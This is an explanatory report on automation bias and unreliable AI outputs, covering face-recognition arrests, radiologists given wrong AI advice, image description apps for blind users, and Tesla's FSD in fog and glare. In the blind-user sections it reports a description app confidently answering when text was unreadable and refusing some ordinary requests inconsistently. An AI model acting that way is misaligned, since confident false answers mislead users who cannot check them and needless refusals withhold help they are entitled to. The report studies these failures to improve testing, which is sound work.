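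Thames Valley Police apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" after the match. If so, officers compared the faces themselves and repeated the software's error. According to Choudhury, the officers who came to interview him said they could see from the pictures that he was not the suspect. His solicitor lists other warning signs in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), including the distance, his lack of convictions and a custody photograph taken more than four years before the crime.

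Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard even without an algorithm's suggestion. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to decide whether a person appeared in a list of candidates from a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used face recognition software daily did no better, so practice alone did not seem to help. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate but still wrong in roughly three cases out of ten.

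An algorithm's decision also changes how people judge faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had more than 300 volunteers rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label stating that a computer or another person had already judged the faces to be the same or different, and others saw no label. The labels did not affect how well volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs, but they shifted the ratings by a full step on the response scale.

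In effect, people also have a threshold for deciding that two images show the same person, and a "same person" label lowers it. The label had the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person, although they trusted human judgement less. Telling reviewers to be sceptical of computers may therefore not be enough. Having them record their own judgement before they see the score would be a more direct remedy.

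### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias (undue trust in a machine's output) by giving clinicians wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

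| Radiologists | Number | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right grade less than half the time after wrong advice. Some readers would have chosen the wrong grade without the advice, so the table overstates the harm it did. Measuring that harm requires a comparison with unaided reading.

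Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists' decisions with and without wrong AI results in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had made up, 12 of them wrong. When the supposed AI missed an abnormality, the radiologists missed it 33.0% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the same X-rays without AI results. When it raised a false alarm, their false positive rate was 86.0%, compared with 51.4%.

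The size of the first effect is uncertain because it comes from only four X-rays. But the same radiologists had also read these images without the AI, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain it. The effect was smaller, with 26.7% missed, when the radiologists believed that the AI's result would not be kept in the patient's file. They may have been less willing to disagree with the AI when a permanent record would show that they had overruled it and been wrong.

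The evidence that time pressure causes uncritical reliance on AI is mixed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% rate is much lower than the other two studies might suggest, perhaps because the experts had already committed to their own answers.

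General training in AI does not remove the effect either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction, including on how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. Doctors who received correct advice on all six scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors on three scored 73.3%. The cases contained no images to interpret, so the result may not carry over exactly to radiology.

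### Testing reliance before release

A hospital or police force can learn how its staff respond to errors by inserting known errors. Airports have done this for years with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real baggage, then tells the screener that the weapon was not real.

The test needs cases with known answers and three conditions: no advice, right advice and wrong advice. Each reviewer should see each case only once, in a randomly chosen condition, so that memory and case difficulty do not distort the comparison. Suppose reviewers judge 100 difficult pairs of faces in each condition, with these results.

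| Advice | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Right | 90 |
| Wrong | 55 |

The reviewers catch 55% of the inserted errors. They miss 45, but would have got 20 of those pairs wrong without any advice, so the advice itself causes 25 mistakes. Right advice gains them 10 correct answers. If e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, reviewers do better with it than without it only if

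(1 − e) × 10 > e × 25

which means that e must be below about 29%. A system can therefore help reviewers on familiar images and mislead them after a distribution shift raises its error rate. Police searches could be above such a limit if many of the people pictured are not in the database.

The test must also count how often reviewers reject correct advice, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every inserted error. The inserted errors should resemble real ones. A random stranger's face is easy to reject, so a face test should use the lookalikes that the software returns, and a hospital test should use scans that the hospital's own system got wrong.

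Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images similar to baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A short test in which half the outputs are wrong would probably make reviewers look more careful than they are in their daily work. Inserting one error per hundred cases is more realistic but requires 10,000 cases to include 100 errors. If reviewers caught 80 of those, the margin of error on their detection rate would be about eight percentage points, and wider if only a few people did the reviewing. An operator would therefore have to spread the test over months of routine work.

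Inserted errors must not harm anyone. A hospital can use old scans of patients whose diagnoses it already knows, and a police force can use photographs of volunteers, as long as the software reveals the inserted error before an officer contacts anybody.

Testing how well staff compare pictures would not have prevented Lipps's arrest, because the detectives misunderstood which picture had produced the match. An assessor could instead give investigators realistic case files in which the suspect is innocent, and a bank record or alibi would show this, but only if they asked for it. Some investigators would be told that the suspect's name came from a face search, and others that it came from an anonymous tip. If fewer of the first group asked for the evidence before seeking a warrant, the difference would measure their reliance on the software.

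### How much trained review catches

Police and vendors can reasonably reply that trained reviewers catch most errors, and that the arrests that reach the news are rare exceptions. West Fargo's investigator did not act on the match. Omnilert's monitoring staff dismissed nearly everything its gun detector flagged, and specialist examiners are clearly better than ordinary users at comparing faces. According to LBC, the British police inspectorate found only "a small number of cases" in which officers had relied too heavily on a face search, and reported that experienced investigators generally understood that they needed corroborating evidence.

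But catching most errors may not be enough if there are many. If 1% of the roughly 300,000 face searches that British police run each year returned a convincing lookalike, and reviewers caught 90% of those, investigators would still receive 300 wrong suspects a year. Nobody has published the real figures, and the forces' poor audit records make them hard to estimate. The inspectors could count only the cases they found, and a wrongly accused person who could not prove an alibi might not be counted as an error.

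Many of the people making these decisions are not specialists. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. According to Biometric Update, these investigators are also more likely to request searches. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification.

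Review seems to work best when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. Even a well-trained reviewer who compares the same two faces again is likely to be misled by the same resemblance. Lipps's bank statements and the location records for Dillon's vehicles did not depend on facial resemblance, and both were available before the arrests.

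## Users who cannot check the output: image description for blind people

A blind person who asks a phone which medicine is in a packet cannot check the answer by looking. They may also have no other evidence comparable to the bank records an investigator can use to check a face match.

With an image description app, the user photographs something, hears a description and can then ask questions about it. Two of the most popular are Seeing AI, made by Microsoft, and Be My AI, part of the Be My Eyes app, which also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Some people use glasses with a built-in camera instead of a phone. In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 290 blind and low-vision people who use AI descriptions. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) report in *AI and Its Use as Assistive Technology for People with Disabilities* that 51% used them at least once a day and 93%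 used them to read text.

### Photographs taken without seeing the screen

Developers train vision models mostly on pictures taken by sighted people, who can check for blur and retake a bad shot. A blind photographer may not know that a label is facing away or that the top of a packet is out of the frame. Someone who is totally blind also has little reason to switch on a lamp, and one person in the foundation's survey asked for the phone's torch to come on automatically. Blind people's photographs therefore differ from the model's training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

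Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, measured how image quality affects product recognition. They took 1,859 photographs from VizWiz, a collection of pictures and questions that blind people had submitted to get help from sighted people. Each photograph showed one household product that the researchers could identify. They asked four models to describe each photograph and counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

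| Fault in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Blur and bad framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
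| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any fault or combination | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 failed on 11 of the 729 good photographs (1.5%) and 284 of the 1,130 faulty ones (25%). Nearly 60% of the faulty photographs had more than one fault. People could identify every product, so the photographs contained enough information to identify them.

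Some of these errors were omissions, such as "beans" without the kind of bean, so fewer than 25% of the descriptions were false. But the researchers left out photographs that most crowd workers found unrecognisable, and a model is most likely to invent something when describing those. All four models are now old, and newer ones probably read blurred labels better.

### Two weeks of ordinary questions

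Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied everyday use in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. They built an app resembling Seeing AI that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks each in late 2024. Participants made 551 diary entries, each containing a photograph, its description and any conversation that followed. Most also rated the result.

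The app's first descriptions were very good, and about 92% contained nothing invented, but it did much worse on follow-ups. Participants asked 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photograph. The app answered 311 (56.6%) fully correctly, gave at least some false information on 122 (22.2%) and declined to answer 59 (10.8%). The rest were incomplete answers, ignored questions and technical failures. Questions about text were the most common kind, and 54 of the 156 answers to them contained something false.

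Most of the app's refusals were for photographs or questions that seemed sensitive, such as those involving a name, an address or someone's appearance. But it refused inconsistently. One participant could not get it to describe their eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance. One of those two also got a complete transcription of a letter about their salary. When text was unreadable, the app gave a confident answer instead of declining.

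Participants rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest scores in only 26 of 446 completed entries. Low scores typically came from people who had found the error straight away, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. Participants could therefore give a high trust score despite an error they hadn't noticed, so user ratings are a poor way to find such errors.

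### What the errors did to people

In the foundation's survey, 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21%) said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people are less able to check the output and use it for more serious purposes. Blind people also use it far more often (only 9% of the sighted users used it daily), so the risk per use may be no higher for them. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as being hurt, and in both cases quoted in the report, the person caught the error.

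**Medication.** One of those respondents photographed a tube of ointment and asked how to use it. The tool answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". This error was obvious because ointment does not come in tablets. In the diary study, the app gave wrong but plausible doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, one of whom noticed an error only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. That person may well have been taking the wrong dose. If so, this is the clearest case of medical harm in these studies, although there is no record of an injury. Of the 86, 39 said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI to read a medicine label, even though several of the tools carry warnings against it.

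**Food.** A tool identified a tin of pears as peaches for a woman whose husband is very allergic to peaches. This was a near miss, as she described only what would probably have happened if he had got the wrong tin. A diary participant asked an app whether some cheese had blue mould, and it answered no, but a friend could see the mould. The app also gave wrong cooking times and temperatures. These errors are well documented, but illness from them is so far only a fear.

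**Documents and money.** Another respondent to the foundation's survey used AI to fill in tax forms that a screen reader could not read, and a person who checked the forms caught errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people for *Misfitting With AI*, and one described an app that read the date 10/01 on some paperwork as 1 October, when the date meant 10 January. Apps also mixed up the columns of tables and skipped the blank spaces on forms. These errors took up people's time and could plausibly lead to fines or lost benefits, though none of these people reported either.

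One diary participant tried the app on a crossing light, although the researchers had told all participants not to base critical decisions on its answers. When asked where something was, the app gave an answer that was at least partly wrong about a third of the time, but there were only about 20 such questions. It is therefore reasonable to fear traffic injuries, but this research neither confirms nor rules them out. Even an accurate description of a photograph can be out of date, because traffic moves and the light can change while the user is listening.

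An AI tool recognised a bottle of lotion but got the variety wrong, and the lotion left white marks on a user's skin that the user didn't know about until someone pointed them out. One of the 26 interviewees had a shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Khmer tradition, and Seeing AI described the dancer as an animal. This is a representational harm, and the interviewee could recognise it only because they already knew what was on the shirt. Errors also embarrass users in public, as when the diary app misread an aeroplane seat number and caused confusion during boarding.

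### Checking without sight

For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) sent 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind people, along with a phone app that either named a product or answered "Don't know". Some products were easy to confuse by touch, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, or dill and oregano. The participants knew they were looking for the app's errors, but they caught only about half. When they repeated the task, they decided faster but did not catch a significantly larger share.

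The simplest way for users to check a description is to take another photograph. This works best when they know what was wrong with the first one, but the apps often fail to explain this. A respondent in Garg and colleagues' survey said that reporting a bad photo is not enough, because "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Most of the 86 respondents took two or three photographs of a product. Nearly half needed two to four minutes to get the information they wanted, and another fifth needed five to nine minutes.

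People also check a description with a second app. This is a weaker check than it seems, because the tools that Garg and colleagues' respondents used most (Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT) all ran on OpenAI models of the same generation at the time. Apps built on similar models can make the same mistake with the same blurred photograph. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees used an older portable scanner as well as an app, which is probably a more independent check.

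Touch and sound are the most independent checks, because they do not use the photograph. One interviewee could tell beans from corn by shaking the tin. Another knew from the fabric that a shirt was the lavender one when Seeing AI identified it as light blue, and a third recognised corn on the cob through its wrapping after an app had suggested ice cream. Smell would distinguish dill from oregano once the jar was open. But tins of pears and peaches probably feel and sound alike, and a dose on a printed label can be read only by sight. Hong and Kacorri point out that touch and smell also do not work for distant objects.

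Experienced users rely on context too. They know that a web address read as "dot corn" ends in "dot com", and they test an app on things they already know before trusting it with anything else. Experience can also make them doubt a correct answer. One interviewee, a teacher, did not believe Be My AI's description of a vending machine in the staff room and had to ask a colleague, who confirmed the machine was there.

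Blind users can check most descriptions with a sighted person, but asking takes time and means sharing private information, such as the contents of a letter or a medicine cabinet. More than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Automation bias may explain some of this, but people who had to confirm every answer with someone sighted would have little reason to use the app.

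### What users gain

The same research team had run a diary study with an older captioning model. In that study, 32% of the model's 316 descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene, and participants rated their satisfaction 2.76 out of 5. With GPT-4o, satisfaction rose to 4.13. One participant, a Paralympic athlete, used the new app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A sculptor used it to learn how his work might look to a sighted person, and eight people used it to read computer screens when their screen-reading software failed.

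Privacy is also a large part of the benefit. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 56% preferred AI to human help when personal privacy mattered most, often because they were embarrassed to discuss personal matters with another person. One respondent's tool had identified a pregnancy test as a pen, and an error like that can force someone to show a stranger what they wanted to keep private. Users also worry about sharing images with companies. In the foundation's survey, 60% of users would rather have sensitive papers read by an AI tool than by a person if the tool did not save or share the images. Among disabled users, the share fell to 17% if the images would go to a technology company.

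Human help is not always available. Volunteers may take time to respond, and Aira, a service with trained interpreters, charges a fee. The realistic alternative to an imperfect description is often a guess or no description, and even a flawed answer can be better than that. A man on a plane asked the diary app about the row of buttons above his seat, and the answer, though inaccurate, helped him begin to make sense of the layout.

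Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 Be My AI users for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025). The users valued its help in understanding their surroundings, social situations and clothes, and when it invented details they relied on memory, hearing, mobility skills or a human helper. In Hildebrandt's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (2026), Anders Søgaard, a University of Copenhagen professor who studies these models, argues instead that systems that hide their guesswork could make people less independent. The same person can become more independent in choosing a shirt but less so in reading a prescription.

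### Testing whether a model declines

Søgaard helped run the test that Hildebrandt describes, which is reported in Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues' *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025). Existing tests relied mostly on clear pictures taken by sighted people, so the researchers first surveyed 106 people to find out what mattered to users. They then gave 13 freely available models five kinds of task, including reading Braille and answering questions about short videos. Models that were reliable in English were often less consistent in other languages.

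Some of the images and videos did not contain enough information for a reliable answer, so a good assistant would have declined to give one. According to Hildebrandt, the models often answered anyway without expressing doubt. Søgaard reports that the models answered the hardest questions most confidently, even when the material did not contain enough information.

A newer test suggests that the models can often recognise unanswerable questions even when they don't decline them. For *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) wrote answerable and unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs and tested three commercial models on them. When simply asked the questions, the models declined 16.3% of the unanswerable ones. When asked whether the photograph contained enough information to answer, they recognised 94.9% of the unanswerable questions, but also wrongly rejected 31.6% of the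 answerable ones.

An app could run this check before every answer. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, 70 of which can be answered from the photograph. At He and Chen's rates, the results would be roughly these.

| Outcome | Answers directly | Checks the photograph first |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question, answered | 69 | 48 |
| Answerable question, declined | 1 | 22 |
| Unanswerable question, answered anyway | 25 | 2 |
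| Unanswerable question, declined | 5 | 28 |

The check prevents 23 baseless answers but causes 21 unnecessary refusals, and after each refusal the user may spend a few more minutes with the camera. That seems worthwhile for a medicine label but excessive for the colour of a mug, so an app might use the check only for some questions. The true rates for blind users could be quite different, because He and Chen did not use photographs taken by blind people and chose questions that were hard to classify. Training can improve the balance. In one small model, He and Chen's method raised the share of correct decisions about whether to answer from 59% to 89%.

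### Running an assessment with blind users

VizWiz is an easy place for an assessor to start. *HalluPrism* (2026) uses 4,319 of its questions to test models, and *Lost in Contrast* (2026) uses its official labels for unanswerable questions. But the pictures have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. The dataset also doesn't show what people ask now that they can have a conversation about a photograph.

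The next step is to have people who will use the app take new photographs at home with their own phones, and to keep the bad ones. The participants should include people who speak languages other than English, and beginners, since everyone in the diary study was an experienced user. Privacy is a problem because the most serious questions involve the most personal papers. Alharbi and colleagues asked their interviewees not to photograph identity cards or medical information, which protected them but left out the cases with the most at stake. An assessor could instead post each participant dummy medicine boxes, invented bank letters and tins of the same size, and would then also know the right answer to every question.

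Participants should rate the severity of errors. Before they learn whether an answer was right, they can report what they would do next and how bad it would be if the answer were wrong. *VIABLE* (2026) instead has an AI model choose up to two failures per answer from a list that includes unsafe advice and a definite answer to a blurry picture, then rank them by severity. This is fast enough for thousands of answers, but an AI judge lacks personal information that affects severity, such as a husband's peach allergy. Garg and colleagues chose human markers partly because AI judges may accept near misses, such as Diet Coke for Coke Zero.

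A score for how well a model declines to answer must penalise both guessing and excessive caution. One such score is dual accuracy, which *Dr. No* (2026) reports for pairs of similar questions, one solvable and one not. A model passes a pair only if it answers the solvable question correctly and declines the other. Suppose an assessor photographs 100 medicine boxes from the front, which shows the name, and from the back, which does not, and asks for the name each time. An app that always answers or always declines fails every pair. An app that correctly names 80 of the fronts and declines 70 of the backs passes between 50 and 70 pairs, depending on how many of those fronts and backs belong to the same boxes.

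The test should not offer "unanswerable" as an option, since users at home do not offer one. The assessor should also ask some questions that can be answered only from the back of the package, such as what the ingredients are, so that an app can't score well by declining whenever it receives a picture of the back. He and Chen found this kind of flaw in the collection of pairs that *Dr. No* uses. Without seeing the picture, a simple program could predict which questions were unanswerable about 90% of the time.

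The results should list, for each level of severity, how many wrong answers participants received and how many they would have acted on. They should also be broken down by person, because participants in the diary study made anywhere from 5 to 62 entries, and a few heavy users could dominate the total. If 20 people each asked 30 questions and 22% of the answers contained something false, there would be about 130 errors. If participants rated one in 20 of those as dangerous, there would be only six or seven dangerous errors to study. These would be enough to show what can go wrong, but too few to tell whether one app is safer than another. Most of the items in the parcels should therefore be medicines and foods that contain allergens.

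## Driver assistance when cameras cannot see the road

Unlike a blind person using a description app, a driver can check a driver-assistance system by looking through the windscreen. But at motorway speed the driver has only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake.

The simplest driver-assistance systems brake when a collision is close or nudge the car back into its lane. The most capable ones steer, accelerate, brake and change lanes for a whole trip. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always watch the road and take over when necessary. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks for help, and at Levels 4 and 5 nobody has to be ready to drive. In the United States, Level 2 is the highest level consumers can buy, apart from a Mercedes system authorised on certain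 roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name. Its software uses camera images to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians and to plan a path. Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times, according to a message to the company from the director of the defects office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator (Topka, 2025).

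Glare can saturate part of a camera's sensor, leaving that part of the image white whatever is in the scene. Fog and dust scatter light, which reduces contrast and can make a grey car hard to distinguish from the fog or dust around it. An assessor has to find out whether the system can still detect what is on the road and, if it can't, whether it detects the failure and warns the driver in time. If the system fails without warning, the driver continues to supervise a system that has stopped detecting hazards.

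### Nine crashes

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, and four of those reports led it to open an investigation in October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each Tesla crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

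In March 2026 the regulator moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that often comes before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, still with one death and one injury, and six more recent incidents to examine. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The risk is hard to judge from these figures without knowing how far those cars drove in glare or fog with FSD engaged.

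In 2024 NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, but by 2026 it described it as a failure of the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. Tesla introduced that software when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

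The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would probably not have affected the other six, and it might not have prevented the three. Nine crashes are too few to measure how well the update works. Even if they were a random sample, three out of nine would be consistent with an update that helps in anywhere from 7% to 70% of such crashes.

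There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Poor labels could hide the failures under investigation. For example, if a crash record mentions fog only when the car's software detected it, a search for "fog" will skip every crash in which the software missed it.

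### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks the lane. If v is the car's speed, r the driver's reaction time and a the rate at which the brakes slow the car, the stopping distance is

d = v × r + v² / (2a)

The first term is the distance the car covers before the driver brakes, and the second is the braking distance. Dividing by v gives the warning time the driver needs:

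w = r + v / (2a)

The table is based on hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and half that rate on a wet one. It uses a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for a driver who is watching the road and 3 seconds for one who has looked away and first has to work out what is happening. These times are illustrative, since real drivers vary a lot. American highway engineers allow 2.5 seconds.

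| Speed | Watching, dry road | Looked away, dry road | Looked away, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 2.5 s (33 m) | 4.0 s (53 m) | 4.9 s (66 m) |
| 50 mph | 3.1 s (69 m) | 4.6 s (103 m) | 6.2 s (138 m) |
| 70 mph | 3.7 s (117 m) | 5.2 s (164 m) | 7.5 s (234 m) |

If an alert comes three seconds before impact at 70 mph on a dry road, a driver who is watching the road still hits the vehicle at about 40 mph, while a driver who has looked away hits it at 70 mph, before braking.

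If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, v is the difference between the two speeds. An attentive driver doing 70 mph behind a lorry doing 30 mph needs about 2.8 seconds.

In thick fog, even a perfect alert about an obstacle can come too late. If visibility is 60 metres, an attentive driver can stop within that distance only from about 45 mph on a dry road or 35 mph on a wet one. The car therefore has to slow down when the fog appears, before there is any obstacle to detect. A system that keeps to 70 mph because the road looks empty is already unsafe, and it can avoid this only by recognising the fog.

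### The regulator's questions as a model

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request is a useful template for assessing any system that depends on a driver to take over, because NHTSA asked for nearly every quantity in the calculation above.

| Information requested | What an assessor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time from an obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it, then to an alert, then to the system disengaging | How much of the available time the software uses up |
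| Time from the last visibility alert to the crash, and speed at impact | Whether the driver had a realistic chance |
| Greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | The highest speed from which the car can still stop |
| Software version in each crash, and whether two particular updates were installed | Whether the fixes worked |
| Miles driven each month in each driving mode | How many crashes to expect by chance |
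| Correct and wrong decisions by the software that detects poor visibility, and its threshold | How many bad conditions it misses to avoid false alerts |
| Research on drivers' reaction times | The value of r |

The intervals in the first two rows add together. Suppose a car at 70 mph is six seconds from a stationary vehicle when a dust cloud comes into view. If the software takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to issue an alert, the driver has three seconds left, which leads to the 40 mph crash described above. If the software were one second faster, a driver watching the road would stop about eight metres short of the vehicle.

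NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. Without this window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The definition also includes poor visibility that somebody identified afterwards or that a customer alleged, so a crash counts even if the car's software never detected it.

The request covers miles by month, driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather or software version. Suppose an old version had six crashes in poor visibility over 3 billion miles, and a new one had a single crash over half a billion. Both have two crashes per billion miles, so the new version is no better. Even with no improvement, the new version would have no crashes over that distance more than a third of the time. An assessor would need to know the miles driven on each version, and how many of them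 were in fog or glare, since a version released in spring might look safer only because it had not yet been used in winter.

NHTSA also wants to know which updates reduced false positives, where the car brakes or slows for poor visibility that is not there. It asks whether those updates made the system miss more real cases. Tesla has good reason to reduce false positives, since a car that brakes unnecessarily on a motorway annoys its driver and may be hit by the car behind. But a higher threshold for "poor visibility" would mean fewer or later warnings in real fog.

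Someone without access to Tesla's data could measure some of these intervals on a closed track. They would drive towards a foam car through artificial fog, film the road and the dashboard together, and repeat the runs at several fog densities after each software update. A trained driver would have to brake in time, so the test would show when the alert came but not how an ordinary driver would respond.

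### Which perception errors lead to collisions

Real crashes are too rare to show which kinds of error are most dangerous. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated automated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across their path. They altered the information that the perception software passes to the software that steers and brakes, so they could study the effect of an error whether it came from a dirty lens, fog or a badly trained model. They ran 8,695 simulations without errors and 9,661 with them.

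Five of the six kinds of error significantly raised the odds of a collision: missing an object, losing a whole region of the view, reporting objects in the wrong direction, reporting objects that were not there, and reporting everything late. The sixth, linear drift, reduced the smallest distance between the car and other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. A study that counted only crashes would have missed this loss of safety margin.

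Fog, dust and glare could plausibly cause missed objects, lost regions and delays, so the result supports NHTSA's attention to lost vehicles and late detection. It also shows that false positives can be dangerous. It doesn't settle which error matters most on a real road, because each error's effect depends on how severe the researchers made it, and a junction with crossing traffic is very different from a motorway in fog.

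### The driver's side of the handover

A driver can't see whether the software has lost track of the car ahead, and low sun may blind a camera behind the windscreen even when a visor shades the driver's eyes. Tesla can reasonably say, though, that a driver who obeys the manual will see fog and slow down without any alert. But NHTSA's letter says the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

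How a warning looks and sounds also affects how quickly drivers react. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us*, a Romanian report, points out that a quieter alert bothers drivers less but is easier to ignore. A driver who is looking away from the screen won't notice a silent yellow message, and at 70 mph the car travels another 31 metres for every second of delay. The change could still be justified if the old alert went off so often that drivers had stopped paying attention to it. The regulator has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affects drivers.

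It also listed 15 examples of how Tesla presents the system and asked whether each was accurate. In one, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla said it could drive in "whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe these claims have less reason to slow down or take over when visibility drops. Topka had already raised a similar concern in 2025, that a planned feature would promote FSD to drowsy drivers.

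People also tend to pay less attention when a machine handles the routine work well, which researchers call automation complacency. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, or that glare or darkness contributed to the crash. If his account is right, none of the visibility warnings in the table above would have come early enough, and the system that monitors whether the driver is awake had already failed.

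### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching. Lidar does something similar with laser light. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's case for using cameras alone. He argued that Tesla's camera software had become so good that adding radar data made the combined result noisier. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

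Radar can pick up misleading reflections, for example from a metal bridge. When radar detects an obstacle that the camera does not, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on. If it always relied on the radar, the car would brake for bridges as well as for real obstacles. A company that uses only cameras avoids this problem and can spend all its effort on improving the camera software.

The argument that cameras can work because people drive with two eyes and a brain is weaker in fog. Human drivers crash in fog too, and careful ones avoid crashing by noticing that they can't see and slowing down. The argument therefore holds only if the software is also good at detecting when its cameras can't see, which NHTSA doubts.

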